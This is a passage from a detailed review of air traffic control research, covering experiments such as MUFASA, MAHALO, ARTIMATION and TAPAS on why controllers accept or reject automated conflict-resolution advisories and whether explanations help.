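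An explanation could even make this kind of refusal firmer. If the software lists everything it took into account and the rule isn't on the list, the controller has good reason to reject the advisory.

### Checking takes too long

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how experienced people decide under time pressure and found that they usually use the first workable option they think of, and seldom compare options side by side. In his account, called *recognition-primed decision making*, they recognise a situation as one of a familiar kind, think of an action that usually works, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead unless they see a flaw.

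Westin adapts this into a model of how a controller reacts to an advisory:

1. The controller picks out cues from the display, such as the angle at which two tracks cross, and searches memory for a similar conflict.
2. If the conflict is familiar, a solution comes to mind almost at once. In less clear cases, the controller applies simple rules about what to look at, when to stop looking and how to choose.
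3. The controller compares the advisory with the resulting solution. If they differ, the controller rejects the advisory, unless it seems better.

By the third step the controller already has a plan, so the time spent checking an advisory may bring little benefit. Let *p* be the time the controller still needs to work out a plan, *c* the time it takes to check the advisory, and *q* the chance that the advisory fails the check. A controller who checks first and falls back on their own plan if necessary needs *c* + *qp* on average. One who ignores the advisory needs *p*. Checking saves time only if

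c < (1 − q)p

If working out a plan takes ten seconds and four in ten advisories fail the check, the check has to take less than six seconds to save time. Once the controller has a plan, *p* is zero and no check is fast enough. An explanation saves time only if it shortens the rest of the check, or makes the advisory more likely to pass, by enough to make up for the time spent reading it.

Controllers should therefore be more likely to use unfamiliar advisories that arrive early. But Westin warns that a controller who hasn't yet assessed the conflict may accept an early advisory blindly. A controller under time pressure might also accept an advisory unchecked to get it out of the way, or might ignore it and use a familiar solution. To interpret a rise or fall in acceptance under load, researchers therefore also need to know how long controllers spent checking and whether they would have caught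 a bad advisory.

### The controller distrusts the source

Westin, Hilburn and Borst, in *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies*, distinguish a person's general disposition to trust automation from the trust that develops as they watch a particular system perform. In their model, trust and workload affect whether a person judges the software worth using. The software's performance then affects trust, so a controller who never uses it misses the experience that might change their mind.

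Distrust should affect familiar advisories too, so researchers can test for it by recording how a controller solves a conflict and later presenting the same solution as if it came from the software. If the controller refuses it, unfamiliarity can't be the reason. A 1987 experiment inspired this method. In it, people were more likely to find fault with "automation" than with themselves, although the automation was a replay of their own work. A refusal might still mean only that the controller has changed their mind, so the method works best with people who solve the same conflict the same way each time.

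Distrust can also hide a lack of understanding. Five of the controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews said they wouldn't need an explanation if they doubted the system, and one said that distrust would make any explanation suspect. An explanation may fail to persuade such controllers because they never took it seriously. Changing the stated source while keeping the manoeuvre and explanation the same would help to separate distrust from a lack of understanding.

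### What happens when a strange option is well explained?

Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, combine conformance and transparency in a grid and give each cell a nickname:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid": a strange manoeuvre for no visible reason | "Peculiar": a strange manoeuvre for a clear reason |
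| **High conformance** | "Confusing": the expected manoeuvre for no visible reason | "Perfect": the expected manoeuvre for a clear reason |

In the grid, the slow-down would be "stupid" if shown only as a line from the aircraft symbol, but "peculiar" if explained well. The grid predicts that the controller will then understand the manoeuvre, but not that they will use it. Bonelli and colleagues separate acceptance even from agreement, since a controller short of time may accept a manoeuvre they disagree with.

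The five explanations make different predictions for the peculiar cell. If controllers refuse strange manoeuvres because they don't understand them, acceptance should rise almost to the level of the perfect cell. If they have other preferences, some will accept more and others less. If the manoeuvre breaks a rule, they should keep refusing it. If checking is the problem, acceptance could fall below that of the stupid cell, because there is now more to read. If they distrust the source, explaining the manoeuvre should make little difference.

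An experiment can test the first of these predictions by comparing two differences in acceptance:

(peculiar − stupid) > (perfect − confusing)

Even this comparison can mislead. If controllers already accept 95 percent of familiar advisories without an explanation, explanations can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points, so almost any improvement for unfamiliar advisories will satisfy the inequality.

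The "confusing" cell is probably misnamed. All eight controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews said they would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment, and seven said they wouldn't need an explanation for it. They would supply their own reason, which may differ from the software's. The rows and columns also aren't fully independent. In Westin's work, controllers given the full solution space diagram used speed more than they had with the simpler ring of headings. A display that makes the slow-down easier to understand might also lead the controller to choose it without being advised to.

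### Copy the controller, explain the software or show the constraints?

Designers who want controllers to use their software can have it suggest what the controllers would do themselves, explain why its own solution is better, or show what is safe without giving advice.

One objection to copying is that controllers gain nothing from advice they would have thought of anyway, and that the software will repeat their mistakes. Westin replies that a familiar proposal still saves effort on routine conflicts, and that designers can copy only good practice. Copying might matter most when a tool is new, and designers could gradually move its advice towards more efficient solutions once controllers are used to it. Software that models a controller's habits could also detect when the habitual solution is unsafe and recommend another, with reasons.

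Making that last reply means conceding a good deal, because the software would then be proposing an unfamiliar manoeuvre and would need to justify it. Westin also warns that people may trust familiar advice more than its quality deserves. Tailored advice could also make handovers harder, because the next controller inherits solutions designed for someone else.

The loss from copying controllers depends on what "better" means. If the software only weights a minute's delay differently from the controller, its solution isn't clearly better, and copying the controller loses little. ERASMUS, a European project that Westin and colleagues discuss in their paper on mismatches, suggests the loss can be much larger. Its software adjusted aircraft speeds more than 15 minutes ahead, by amounts too small for controllers to notice, and reduced unresolved conflicts by up to 80 percent. If A and B were each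 15 minutes from the crossing point, slowing A by about 28 knots, or 6 percent, would restore 5 miles of separation. Software that copied controllers who seldom use speed changes would rarely propose this.

ERASMUS avoided the problem of acceptance by making changes without controllers' approval. The controllers weren't bothered, and half of them questioned whether they needed to see the software's reasoning. But they couldn't check changes they didn't notice, so the approach offers little guidance for advisories that a controller has to approve.

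Explaining an advisory could preserve these gains while leaving the controller in charge. One controller told Fennedy and colleagues that an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the software had detected something they had missed. But the explanation also has to be worth the time it takes. When they imagined disagreeing with an advisory, only four of the eight controllers wanted an explanation, and some of the others mentioned the extra time needed to review the reasoning.

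Controllers could do some of that reading away from live traffic. Six of the eight controllers wanted explanations when the aim was to learn from the software, and the other two said such explanations mattered more after live operations than during them. A controller who has studied the slow-down in a replay might find it more familiar and quicker to check the next time.

Showing constraints avoids the disagreement. On a solution space diagram, one controller can turn A and another can slow it down, and both can see that their choice is safe. Designers don't have to guess each person's preferences or decide when advice should appear. This suits controllers who understand the traffic but prefer different trade-offs, and they need to trust only the display's calculation of what is safe.

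However, the controller still has to find the solution, which is the work an advisory was meant to save. Westin expects controllers to have less time for this as traffic grows and they spend more of their day supervising software. The diagram also doesn't encourage a controller who always turns aircraft to consider slowing one down. It may affect safety margins too, as Westin noticed that controllers sometimes steered close to the boundary once they could see exactly where it was. Like an advisory, the diagram doesn't show constraints that its designers left out.

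After the MAHALO experiments, Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which controllers set some of the software's parameters, starting with the separation margin, and the software optimises the rest. A controller who set an 8-mile margin for A and B might receive a suggestion to turn one aircraft right by about eight degrees or slow it to about 416 knots. Either would keep the margin, but the software would still have to choose between a detour and a delay.

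## Experiments that gave controllers their own past solutions

Researchers cannot easily use an ordinary algorithm to test whether controllers prefer familiar advice, because they cannot guarantee that its proposals match what a particular controller would have done. MUFASA, a project within the European programme to modernise air traffic management, used no algorithm. Its researchers recorded how controllers solved a set of conflicts. They later showed each controller some of their own solutions and some of a colleague's, and said that all of them came from automation. Westin and colleagues reported the results in 2013, and Westin's thesis on conformance describes the experiment in more detail.

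### How the experiment worked

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked en-route positions, three were finishing their en-route training, and one worked in a tower. On average they had two and a half years' experience.

In the first week, each controller handled sixteen two-minute scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, plus other traffic to keep the controller busy. The researchers made the sixteen scenarios from four conflicts, rotating each into four versions and renaming the waypoints so that controllers would solve the same problem four times without recognising it. All the aircraft flew at the same level, so controllers could change only headings and speeds. They used the simpler form of the solution space diagram, the ring of headings at the aircraft's current speed. The simulator ran at four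 times normal speed.

The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. Half of each controller's advisories repeated the controller's own solution to the same scenario. The other half came from a colleague who had moved the other aircraft, given a different type of instruction or turned the aircraft the other way. For example, a controller who had turned aircraft B to the right might receive an advisory to slow aircraft A, as a colleague had done. Both kinds of advisory resolved the conflict.

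In the final week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again, this time with the advisories. A beep sounded, the ring opened around one of the two aircraft, and an orange line or circle showed the proposed heading or speed. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advisory, and could solve the conflict another way after rejecting it. The researchers had told the controllers that every advisory would work but might not be the best solution, and had encouraged them to look for ones they preferred. Afterwards, the controllers said they hadn't recognised any of the advisories as their own.

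Some advisories took effect only if the controller accepted them, and others took effect unless the controller rejected them. The researchers found no difference between the two rules and combined the results. The rules lead to different outcomes only when a controller doesn't answer in time, which seldom happened, so the experiment can't show what happens when a controller is too busy to answer.

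### What the controllers accepted

Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8 percent. The procedure Westin describes, with sixteen advised scenarios for each controller, would produce only 256 advisories. Perhaps each controller completed the set twice, once under each rule.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
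| Mean time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Mean time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers also gave their own solutions higher agreement ratings. The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant (p < 0.01 for each).

Every advisory carried the same label, so a general distrust of automation can't explain why controllers accepted their own solutions more often. Local rules are also an unlikely reason because the sector was invented, though controllers may have brought habits from their own sectors. They took about a second longer to respond to a colleague's solution, which fits the idea that an unfamiliar proposal needs more checking. They usually answered well within the 15 seconds, so few refusals can have been due to running out of time, though some controllers may have wanted to get back to the other traffic.

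The two main remaining explanations are that controllers understood their colleagues' solutions less well, or that they understood them but preferred something else. The experiment can't distinguish between these because it didn't test what controllers understood. Westin recommends that future studies measure this.

Controllers took longer to reject a colleague's solution than to reject their own. Westin had expected the opposite, since a proposal far from a controller's own plan should be easy to dismiss. Westin attributes this to some of the rejected "own" solutions being poor matches for how the controller worked. Controllers may also have spent longer looking for a reason to accept an unexpected proposal before rejecting it.

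Controllers accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, even though the advisories came without reasons. This is good evidence that controllers don't refuse an option just because they wouldn't have chosen it. But these options were only mildly unfamiliar, because another controller at the same centre had used each one a few weeks earlier with the same display. None was a solution that only an optimising program would propose.

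The controllers also seem to have changed their habits in the simulator. While working without advice, they often changed aircraft speeds in two of the four scenarios. In two scenarios, nearly four out of five solutions sent the controlled aircraft ahead of the other. Controllers normally avoid both kinds of solution. The planned conflicts favoured some of these solutions, and Westin thinks the solution space diagram also encouraged unusual ones by making them visible.

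Every advisory was safe, and the controllers knew it. A controller who accepted all of them without looking would have resolved every planned conflict. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how well controllers judged the advice. It also counts all rejections the same, whether a controller refuses a colleague's solution because it adds unnecessary distance, which may be good judgement, or because the reason for it isn't clear, which may be a missed opportunity.

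To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to compare each rejected advisory with what the controller did instead, in terms of delay, distance and the separation between aircraft. They would also have needed to include some unsafe advisories, to find out whether the controllers who accepted the most advice were also the ones who missed its faults.

### Did busy controllers check less?

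Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advisories in complex traffic, with 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and 57.0 percent in simpler traffic, with 3 to 8. The researchers suggested that under time pressure controllers had stopped evaluating advisories too early, which they called *premature closure*. Comments from several controllers after the sessions support this. They said that when busy they felt "driven" by the display and cut short their assessment of conflicts. Controllers also answered slightly faster in complex traffic, averaging 5.1 seconds compared with 5.7, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

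Later in the thesis, Westin concludes nearly the opposite, that controllers evaluated the advice adequately when busy and had time to try alternatives in quiet traffic. The response times partly support this view. If busy controllers had stopped looking closely, they should have taken about as long over their own solutions as over a colleague's. In complex traffic they took 4.5 seconds over their own and 5.8 over a colleague's, a wider gap than the 5.4 and 6.1 seconds in simpler traffic. But busy controllers also gave the two kinds of solution more similar agreement ratings, as they would if they were noticing less. Neither pattern was statistically significant.

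The conflicts themselves may have caused the difference, because two of the four always appeared in heavy traffic and the other two always appeared in light traffic. Westin analysed the solutions from the first week and found that controllers agreed much more in the two busy scenarios. The same aircraft ended up in front in 92 and 94 percent of solutions in those scenarios, compared with 64 and 77 percent in the quieter ones.

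In a busy scenario, a colleague's solution would usually put the aircraft in the order the controller wanted, even if it moved a different aircraft than the controller would have. Controllers could have accepted more advice for that reason, while checking it just as much. Presenting each conflict in both kinds of traffic would separate the two effects.

### Why refuse your own solution?

According to Westin, controllers rejected 64 of the 256 advisories based on their own solutions, or 25 percent. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's project page for the follow-up studies, gives 61, or 23.8 percent. Neither source explains the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.

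Controllers rejected 43.4 percent of their colleagues' solutions. If they reject 25 percent of their own, more than half of the refusals of colleagues' solutions might have happened even without a mismatch between the advice and the controller's habits.

The "own" solutions may not always have been exact copies. Westin calls them exact replays, but Westin, Borst and Hilburn describe them in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* as a mixture of exact copies and averages over several attempts. If a controller had turned an aircraft 10 degrees once and 30 degrees another time, the average would be a 20-degree turn, which the controller had never ordered.

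Controllers may also have decided against reusing a solution after seeing how it worked out, since each scenario continued after they solved the conflict. The unaided runs always came first, so the researchers couldn't separate this kind of learning from other effects of practice.

The follow-up studies also tested whether controllers were biased against automation or against advice in general, whether the display made the advice clear enough, and whether controllers solved conflicts consistently. The participants were five experienced approach controllers and nine trainees, all from Sweden.

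The new conflict was much like the one between A and B. Two aircraft flying at the same speed, one west and the other north, were on course to collide in a sector with about twenty others. The simulator ran at twice normal speed, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. This time the researchers based each person's "own" advisory on the most persistent pattern in four attempts at the conflict.

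### Advice from a human or a machine

The five experienced controllers each took part in two sessions. Before one, the researchers told them that an air traffic controller had made all the advisories, and before the other, that automation had generated them. A label beside each advisory also showed this source. Each controller received four advisories, one for each combination of label and type of solution.

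The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 solutions. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution labelled as automation. With only one rejection, the experiment couldn't show whether the label or familiarity affected acceptance.

Several features of the design may have encouraged this. The advisories appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, whereas the same controllers had waited at least 32 seconds before acting on the conflict in the earlier unaided runs. The researchers chose this timing so that the controllers would judge the advice before they had a plan of their own, but it may also have made blind acceptance easier. The controllers again knew that every advisory was safe. Two of the five agreed that they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that there was "no reason to distrust them".

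When asked to compare the two sources directly, the controllers slightly favoured the human, rating the human's solutions as safer, more efficient and closer to what they would have done, although both sources had offered identical solutions. But two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout, so the preference came from only three people. A separate questionnaire found high trust in both sources.

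This is the closest the project came to testing distrust by changing the stated source of the same manoeuvre. The result doesn't rule out distrust as a reason for the refusals at Shannon, because the Swedish controllers differed from the Shannon group in experience and type of work, and had a slower simulation and twice as long to answer. The labels also differed only slightly, and the controllers may have paid little attention to the difference.

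### A fuller display

The nine trainees tried both versions of the solution space diagram, the ring and the full diagram. Westin expected that with the full diagram it would matter less whether a solution was the trainee's own.

| | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With the ring | 13 of 18 | 72.2% |
| With the full diagram | 13 of 18 | 72.2% |
| Own solution | 14 of 18 | 77.8% |
| Colleague's solution | 12 of 18 | 66.7% |

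The display made no difference to overall acceptance. Trainees accepted their own solutions slightly more often, as the Shannon controllers had, but the difference was only two advisories and could easily have been due to chance. In a sample this small, even a difference as large as the one at Shannon would have been only about three advisories.

In the questionnaires, the trainees strongly preferred the full diagram and felt that it helped them understand why the software had suggested a solution, but they didn't accept more suggestions with it. This is only weak evidence against lack of understanding as the main reason for refusals, because the trainees rated their own understanding and nobody checked it. The diagram also gives no reason for preferring one safe option to another, so they may have understood the traffic better but not the software's choice.

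The trainees found the full diagram more cluttered. Their median response time to a colleague's solution was 13.3 seconds with the full diagram and 10.2 with the ring. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with a richer display taking longer to check.

The trainees also made more speed changes with the full diagram, but Westin and colleagues caution that three trainees accounted for most of this increase. The median number of speed changes was the same with both displays, and the overall difference was just short of statistical significance.

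Even so, the increase raises a problem for the experiment, because the researchers had recorded every trainee's "own" solution with the ring. If the full diagram led someone to prefer a speed change, the heading change they had used earlier was no longer the familiar option. With the full diagram, trainees agreed most with their colleagues' solutions, though this could have been chance. Westin suggests that the display drew their attention to possibilities they had missed the first time. Software that learns a controller's habits might therefore have to relearn them whenever the display changes.

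### How consistent are controllers?

*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) analysed how the same fourteen participants had solved the right-angle conflict before they received any advice. Each had faced it four times, among other scenarios, without being told that it was repeated. The researchers counted a participant as consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched.

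Whether two solutions match depends on what is compared. Aircraft A is flying east and B north, and three of the possible solutions are these:

| Solution | Aircraft that moves | Where it passes | Aircraft in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn A right | A | Behind B | B |
| Turn B left | B | Behind A | A |
| Turn B right | B | Ahead of A | B |

All three instructions are different, but a controller who likes to turn one aircraft behind the other could regard the first two as the same solution. A controller who cares only that B goes first could regard the first and third as the same.

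Participants were fairly consistent in their broad strategy. Eleven of the fourteen, including all five experienced controllers, usually turned the aircraft to the same side of the other one. Seven of the eleven usually turned it behind the other aircraft and four ahead. Eight of the fourteen usually put the same aircraft in front.

Participants were much less consistent in the details. Eight started with one aircraft in two attempts and with the other aircraft in the other two. Only three usually chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction, and only one of those did so all four times. In 22 of the 56 attempts, participants gave more than one instruction to the pair. Some did this to share the delay between the two aircraft, while others seem to have been correcting a first instruction that hadn't worked.

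The Shannon controllers had been similarly inconsistent. In one of their four scenarios, Westin found 32 different solutions among 63 attempts, and only one of the sixteen controllers was consistent down to the direction of the manoeuvre.

This makes it easier to explain why controllers refused their own solutions. The MUFASA researchers had matched advisories by aircraft, type of instruction and direction, the details in which controllers varied most. A controller's "own" solution was therefore one they had used before, but not necessarily the one they would normally use. A colleague's solution could also be close to a controller's usual strategy. Someone who always turns one aircraft behind the other might find "turn B left" as natural as "turn A right", even if the researchers classed it as a colleague's solution. Both errors would make the two kinds of advisory more alike, so familiarity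 may matter more than the 18-point difference in acceptance suggests.

It is unclear whether inconsistency accounts for all the refusals. If controllers always accepted a replay of their usual solution, and rejected a replay of an unusual one 43.4 percent of the time, as they did a colleague's solution, nearly six in ten replays would have to show an unusual solution to produce a 25 percent rejection rate. That is possible if solutions vary as much as they did at Shannon, but nobody has compared the rejected replays with how consistent each controller was on that conflict. Westin and colleagues conclude only that inconsistency could have caused the refusals.

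Four attempts per conflict are also too few to establish a person's habits with much confidence. Westin would have liked about twenty.

The time at which participants first acted on the conflict also varied, from 23 to 80 seconds into the two-minute scenario. Eight of the fourteen stayed within a 15-second window across their four attempts, while the other six varied by 22 to 35 seconds. For those six, an advisory that always appeared at the same moment would sometimes arrive before they had considered the conflict and sometimes after they had solved it.

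Asking controllers what they prefer might not solve the problem. After the simulation, Westin and colleagues showed the participants a picture of the conflict and asked how they would resolve it. None said they would turn the northbound aircraft behind the westbound one, although they had done so in about a third of their attempts. Four said they would turn the westbound aircraft behind the northbound one.

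## Experiments that vary the explanation

The replay experiments did not show whether controllers had understood the solutions they rejected. A more direct test of whether understanding matters is to keep the advisory the same and vary how much the display shows about it.

### Three kinds of advice on three displays

MAHALO varied the display and the familiarity of the advice together. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian controllers averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5, compared with 2.5 in MUFASA.

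Each controller first solved six conflicts by hand, repeating each conflict six times. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised software that handled the routine traffic and proposed a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The software gave three kinds of advisory. *Personal* advisories followed the controller's own pattern of solutions, and *group* advisories followed the pattern of the participants as a whole. *Optimised* advisories used neither pattern and were designed to prevent a loss of separation with as little deviation from the route as possible.

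Each kind appeared on three displays: a line showing the proposed heading, the line with a solution space diagram, and both of these with text giving the target CPA. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts. The tracks met at 68 degrees in scenario A and at 134 degrees in scenario B.

Controllers could carry out the advisory as given or *nudge* it, which meant keeping the turn but altering the heading by a few degrees. They could also turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedes could reject the advisory outright and move the other aircraft. Italian controllers who thought the software had picked the wrong aircraft had to move it anyway, so acceptance meant something different in the two countries, and the researchers analysed the two groups separately. After each response the simulator paused, and the controller rated how much they agreed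 with the advisory, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood why the software had suggested it.

### Why optimised advice did well in Italy and badly in Sweden

If controllers always preferred their own way of working, personal advisories should have come out ahead everywhere. They didn't.

| Scenario | Target CPA of the optimised advisory | What controllers did with it | Which advice they agreed with most |
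|---|---|---|---|
| Italy A | 6.6 miles | Usually accepted it as given | Optimised |
| Italy B | 7.7 miles | No significant difference from other advice | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden A | 10.7 miles | Often nudged it | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden B | 10.5 miles | Often nudged it or made a larger change | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

In Italy A, controllers changed the passing distance of optimised advisories by an average of 0.54 miles, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advisories and 1.52 miles for group ones. In Sweden B, they changed the optimised advisories most.

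In both countries, a program produced the optimised advice by selecting how far apart the aircraft should pass and how far ahead to act. The researchers gave it different options in each country, and the resulting advice was quite different. The Italian advisories came 20 seconds into the scenario, earlier than most personal ones, and were for a turn of about 15 degrees. The Swedish advisories came after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most personal ones, and had a much wider target margin.

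Aircraft A and B from the earlier example illustrate the effect of combining a wide margin with a late turn. Ten minutes before they would collide, A needs to turn about 7 degrees to pass 6.6 miles from B. Five minutes before, it needs to turn 21 degrees to pass at 10.5 miles, although 10 degrees would be enough to restore the 5-mile minimum. Many controllers would regard the other 11 degrees as waste.

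The delay itself may also have mattered. In the earlier Swedish study of consistency, participants first acted between 23 and 80 seconds into a scenario that also ran at twice normal speed. If the MAHALO controllers worked at a similar pace, they would already have had a plan when the optimised advisory appeared, and little reason to check the advisory.

Margin and timing can't be the whole explanation, though. In Sweden A, the optimised advice came just as late and had a slightly wider target margin, yet controllers agreed with it about as much as with personal advice. They still changed its passing distance by 2 miles on average, so a controller could agree with an advisory in general but want a different margin. The three kinds of advice also differed in which aircraft moved and which way it turned. Because all these factors varied together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

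The personal advisories were also a poor test of familiarity. Westin and colleagues had to infer each controller's habits from only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn and the margin. In Italy A, controllers who saw only the line rated personal advisories as *less* like their own solutions than the optimised ones. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the European Commission's CORDIS portal, reports that every advisory gave one instruction to one aircraft, so a controller who liked to turn both aircraft slightly never received a truly personal solution. MAHALO's mixed results are therefore weak evidence against MUFASA's finding that controllers prefer their own solutions.

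### Did a fuller display help?

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to advisories when the display revealed more. The display had no significant overall effect on any measure, and controllers tended to respond slightly worse when it revealed more.

The fuller displays also did not help most where the software and the controller disagreed, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Only Italy B showed a significant interaction between the kind of advice and the display. As the display showed more, controllers there agreed more with group advisories but less with both personal and optimised ones.

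This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because controllers already felt they understood most of the advice. In Sweden, even with the line alone, the middle half of the understanding ratings for personal advisories lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale, which left little room for improvement. Each controller had also met the same two conflicts six times in the first phase and then met each of them nine more times. By the later runs, they can't have learned much from a diagram of the traffic. The text also gave no reason for the target margin.

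For acceptance, the researchers compared all nine combinations of advice and display in a single test. The results were significant in three of the four scenarios, but this kind of test doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the advice, and the follow-up comparisons mostly concerned the kind of advice. MAHALO therefore provides no sign that a fuller display raised acceptance, but it didn't rule out a modest effect.

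### The role of the preferred margin

Westin and colleagues noticed that controllers seemed to fall into two groups based on how much separation they had left between aircraft in the first phase. For each scenario, they therefore split each country's controllers in half by how far their average separation was from the optimised advisory's target, and compared how the two halves responded to optimised advice.

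When the display showed more, controllers whose usual margin was close to the target tended to respond as well or better, while those whose margin was further away tended to respond worse. In Italy B, with the fullest display, the median controller in the closer group left the passing distance unchanged, while the median controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. The closer group also accepted more of the advice as given.

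With the fullest display, both groups in Sweden B reduced the 10.5-mile margin, by a median of about 1 mile in the closer group and 3.2 miles in the other. A 3.2-mile reduction left a margin of roughly 7.3 miles, within the range that the Italian program had targeted from the start.

This is the best evidence so far that differences in preference cause some of the refusals. Once the text includes the figure of 10.5 miles, a controller who normally leaves 7 knows exactly what to change, so the explanation has worked even though acceptance falls.

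The ratings of understanding also varied with preference. In Italy A, with the fullest display, controllers in the closer group said they understood the optimised advice better than those in the other group, although both groups saw the same diagram and text. Some controllers may have given a low rating to "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" because they thought the suggestion was bad. If so, the rating partly measures approval, and researchers would need to ask factual questions to measure understanding.

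But the group comparison has weaknesses. The researchers chose it after seeing how the margins were distributed, and each group had only seven or nine people. In Italy B, a controller 1 mile from the target was in one group and a controller 1.1 miles away was in the other.

Westin and colleagues also compared the groups on seven measures across three displays and four scenarios. About four of these 84 comparisons would reach significance by chance, and they report 11. The closer group responded better in ten of the 11, so the pattern probably isn't pure chance, but the measures overlap too much for these to count as ten independent results. In the exception, Italy A with the line alone, the group further from the target agreed more with the advice.

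The claim that a fuller display *widened* the gap between the groups is less certain. The difference in acceptance was statistically significant with the fullest display in Italy B. With the two simpler displays, it was in the same direction but not significant. This doesn't prove that the difference grew, and the researchers don't report testing whether it did.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude, in guidelines based on the project (*Learning for Air Traffic Management*), that controllers benefited most from personalised advice with little explanation, and that transparency isn't needed as long as the software is doing the right thing. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Italy A, where controllers agreed more with optimised advice. The second assumes that somebody can tell when the software is doing the right thing. A good explanation of bad advice ought to lower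 acceptance, as CORDIS points out, but MAHALO had no condition with deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether a diagram or a text would have helped controllers catch a mistake.

### A bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

In ARTIMATION, Hurter and colleagues compared displays that showed much more information. They tested 21 people on the three displays built from their genetic algorithm: the proposed solution alone, a heat map of the paths the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard of the solution and its alternatives. They report ten experts and 11 students in the abstract, but 11 experts and ten students in the description of the method. The second count matches the numbers in their debriefings. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to leave for their first control centre.

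Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they would choose and answered questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
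| Understood why the software proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the software proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Tool would help them solve conflicts faster | 3.22 | 3.11 | 2.89 |

Participants found the solution harder to understand with the heat map and storyboard, and did not feel they understood the reasons for it any better. The solution alone showed how close the aircraft would come to each other, which may have been most of the explanation an experienced controller needed.

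These averages deserve some caution because the table probably covers only some of the participants. Nearly all of them are exact ninths, such as 41/9 for 4.56 and 32/9 for 3.56, and whole-number ratings from 21 people can't average either figure. Hurter and colleagues also give separate expert and student averages for understanding how the solution came about. Across the three displays, these fall from 4.0 to 3.5 to 3.2 for the experts and from 4.4 to 4.1 to 3.7 for the students. The added explanations don't help in either set of figures. When the researchers combined the two questions about understanding, only the difference between the bare solution and the storyboard was significant.

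The experts agreed with the proposed solutions less often than the students did, and the difference was clearest with the heat map. The experts also rated the bare solution as more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard, while the students' ratings showed no significant preference. In the debriefing, all 11 experts and six of the students preferred the bare solution. Three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

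Trust didn't differ significantly between the displays, although the students trusted the solutions more than the experts did. The performance results are participants' own estimates of whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate, a poor substitute for checking the solutions they drew. The researchers also recorded brain activity and calculated an index meant to measure instinctive approval. The index was highest for the heat map among students and for the storyboard among experts, contrary to the experts' stated preference, but none of these differences was significant.

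Several experts had objections that no display could have answered, because they disagreed with the algorithm's strategy. They prefer to spread a delay over several flights so that no single flight is delayed too much, whereas the algorithm tended to move as few aircraft as possible. Experts also tended to treat their own solution as the standard for judging the software's. Students were more willing to give the two equal consideration, and they more often began to doubt themselves when the software's proposal differed from theirs. That makes students easier to persuade, which would be a risk if the proposal were wrong.

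Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a decision is urgent, and using them in training or in reviews after a shift. The experts preferred the bare solution mainly because it let them decide faster. But everyone had to spend at least 30 seconds on each display, twice the time MUFASA allowed for an entire decision. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much time an explanation adds, or what happens if a controller has to read it while other aircraft are calling.

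### Accepting a solution one wouldn't have chosen

The validation of TAPAS came closer to working conditions. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, connected their program to the Spanish controllers' operational platform. Over three days, controllers handled recorded traffic from the summer of 2019 in two high-altitude sectors above Madrid, while a person played the pilots. The controllers worked without the planning colleague who normally assists them.

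The program had learned from a year of traffic around Barcelona and looked ten minutes ahead. It could move an aircraft by one flight level, turn it by 10 or 20 degrees, change its speed by 7 knots or send it directly to a later point on its route. A table described each conflict and ranked the possible instructions. The controller decided whether to use an instruction at the two lower levels of automation, while at the highest level the software carried out its solution and the controller monitored it.

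Controllers sometimes disagreed with the solutions but still tended to accept those that resolved the conflict. They said further explanation wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding, because they had little time and could already see from experience what was going on. They wanted a single solution by default, with the option of looking for others.

If this is typical, unfamiliarity may be less of an obstacle than the other experiments suggest. But the evidence is thin. Valle and colleagues relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions, don't give the number of participants, and made no controlled comparison between displays. Also, at the highest level of automation, a controller "accepts" a solution just by letting it go ahead.

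The researchers tested what happened when the software malfunctioned at that level. In every run, the controller noticed, took over and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues expected this of well-trained controllers, but the controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they had used.

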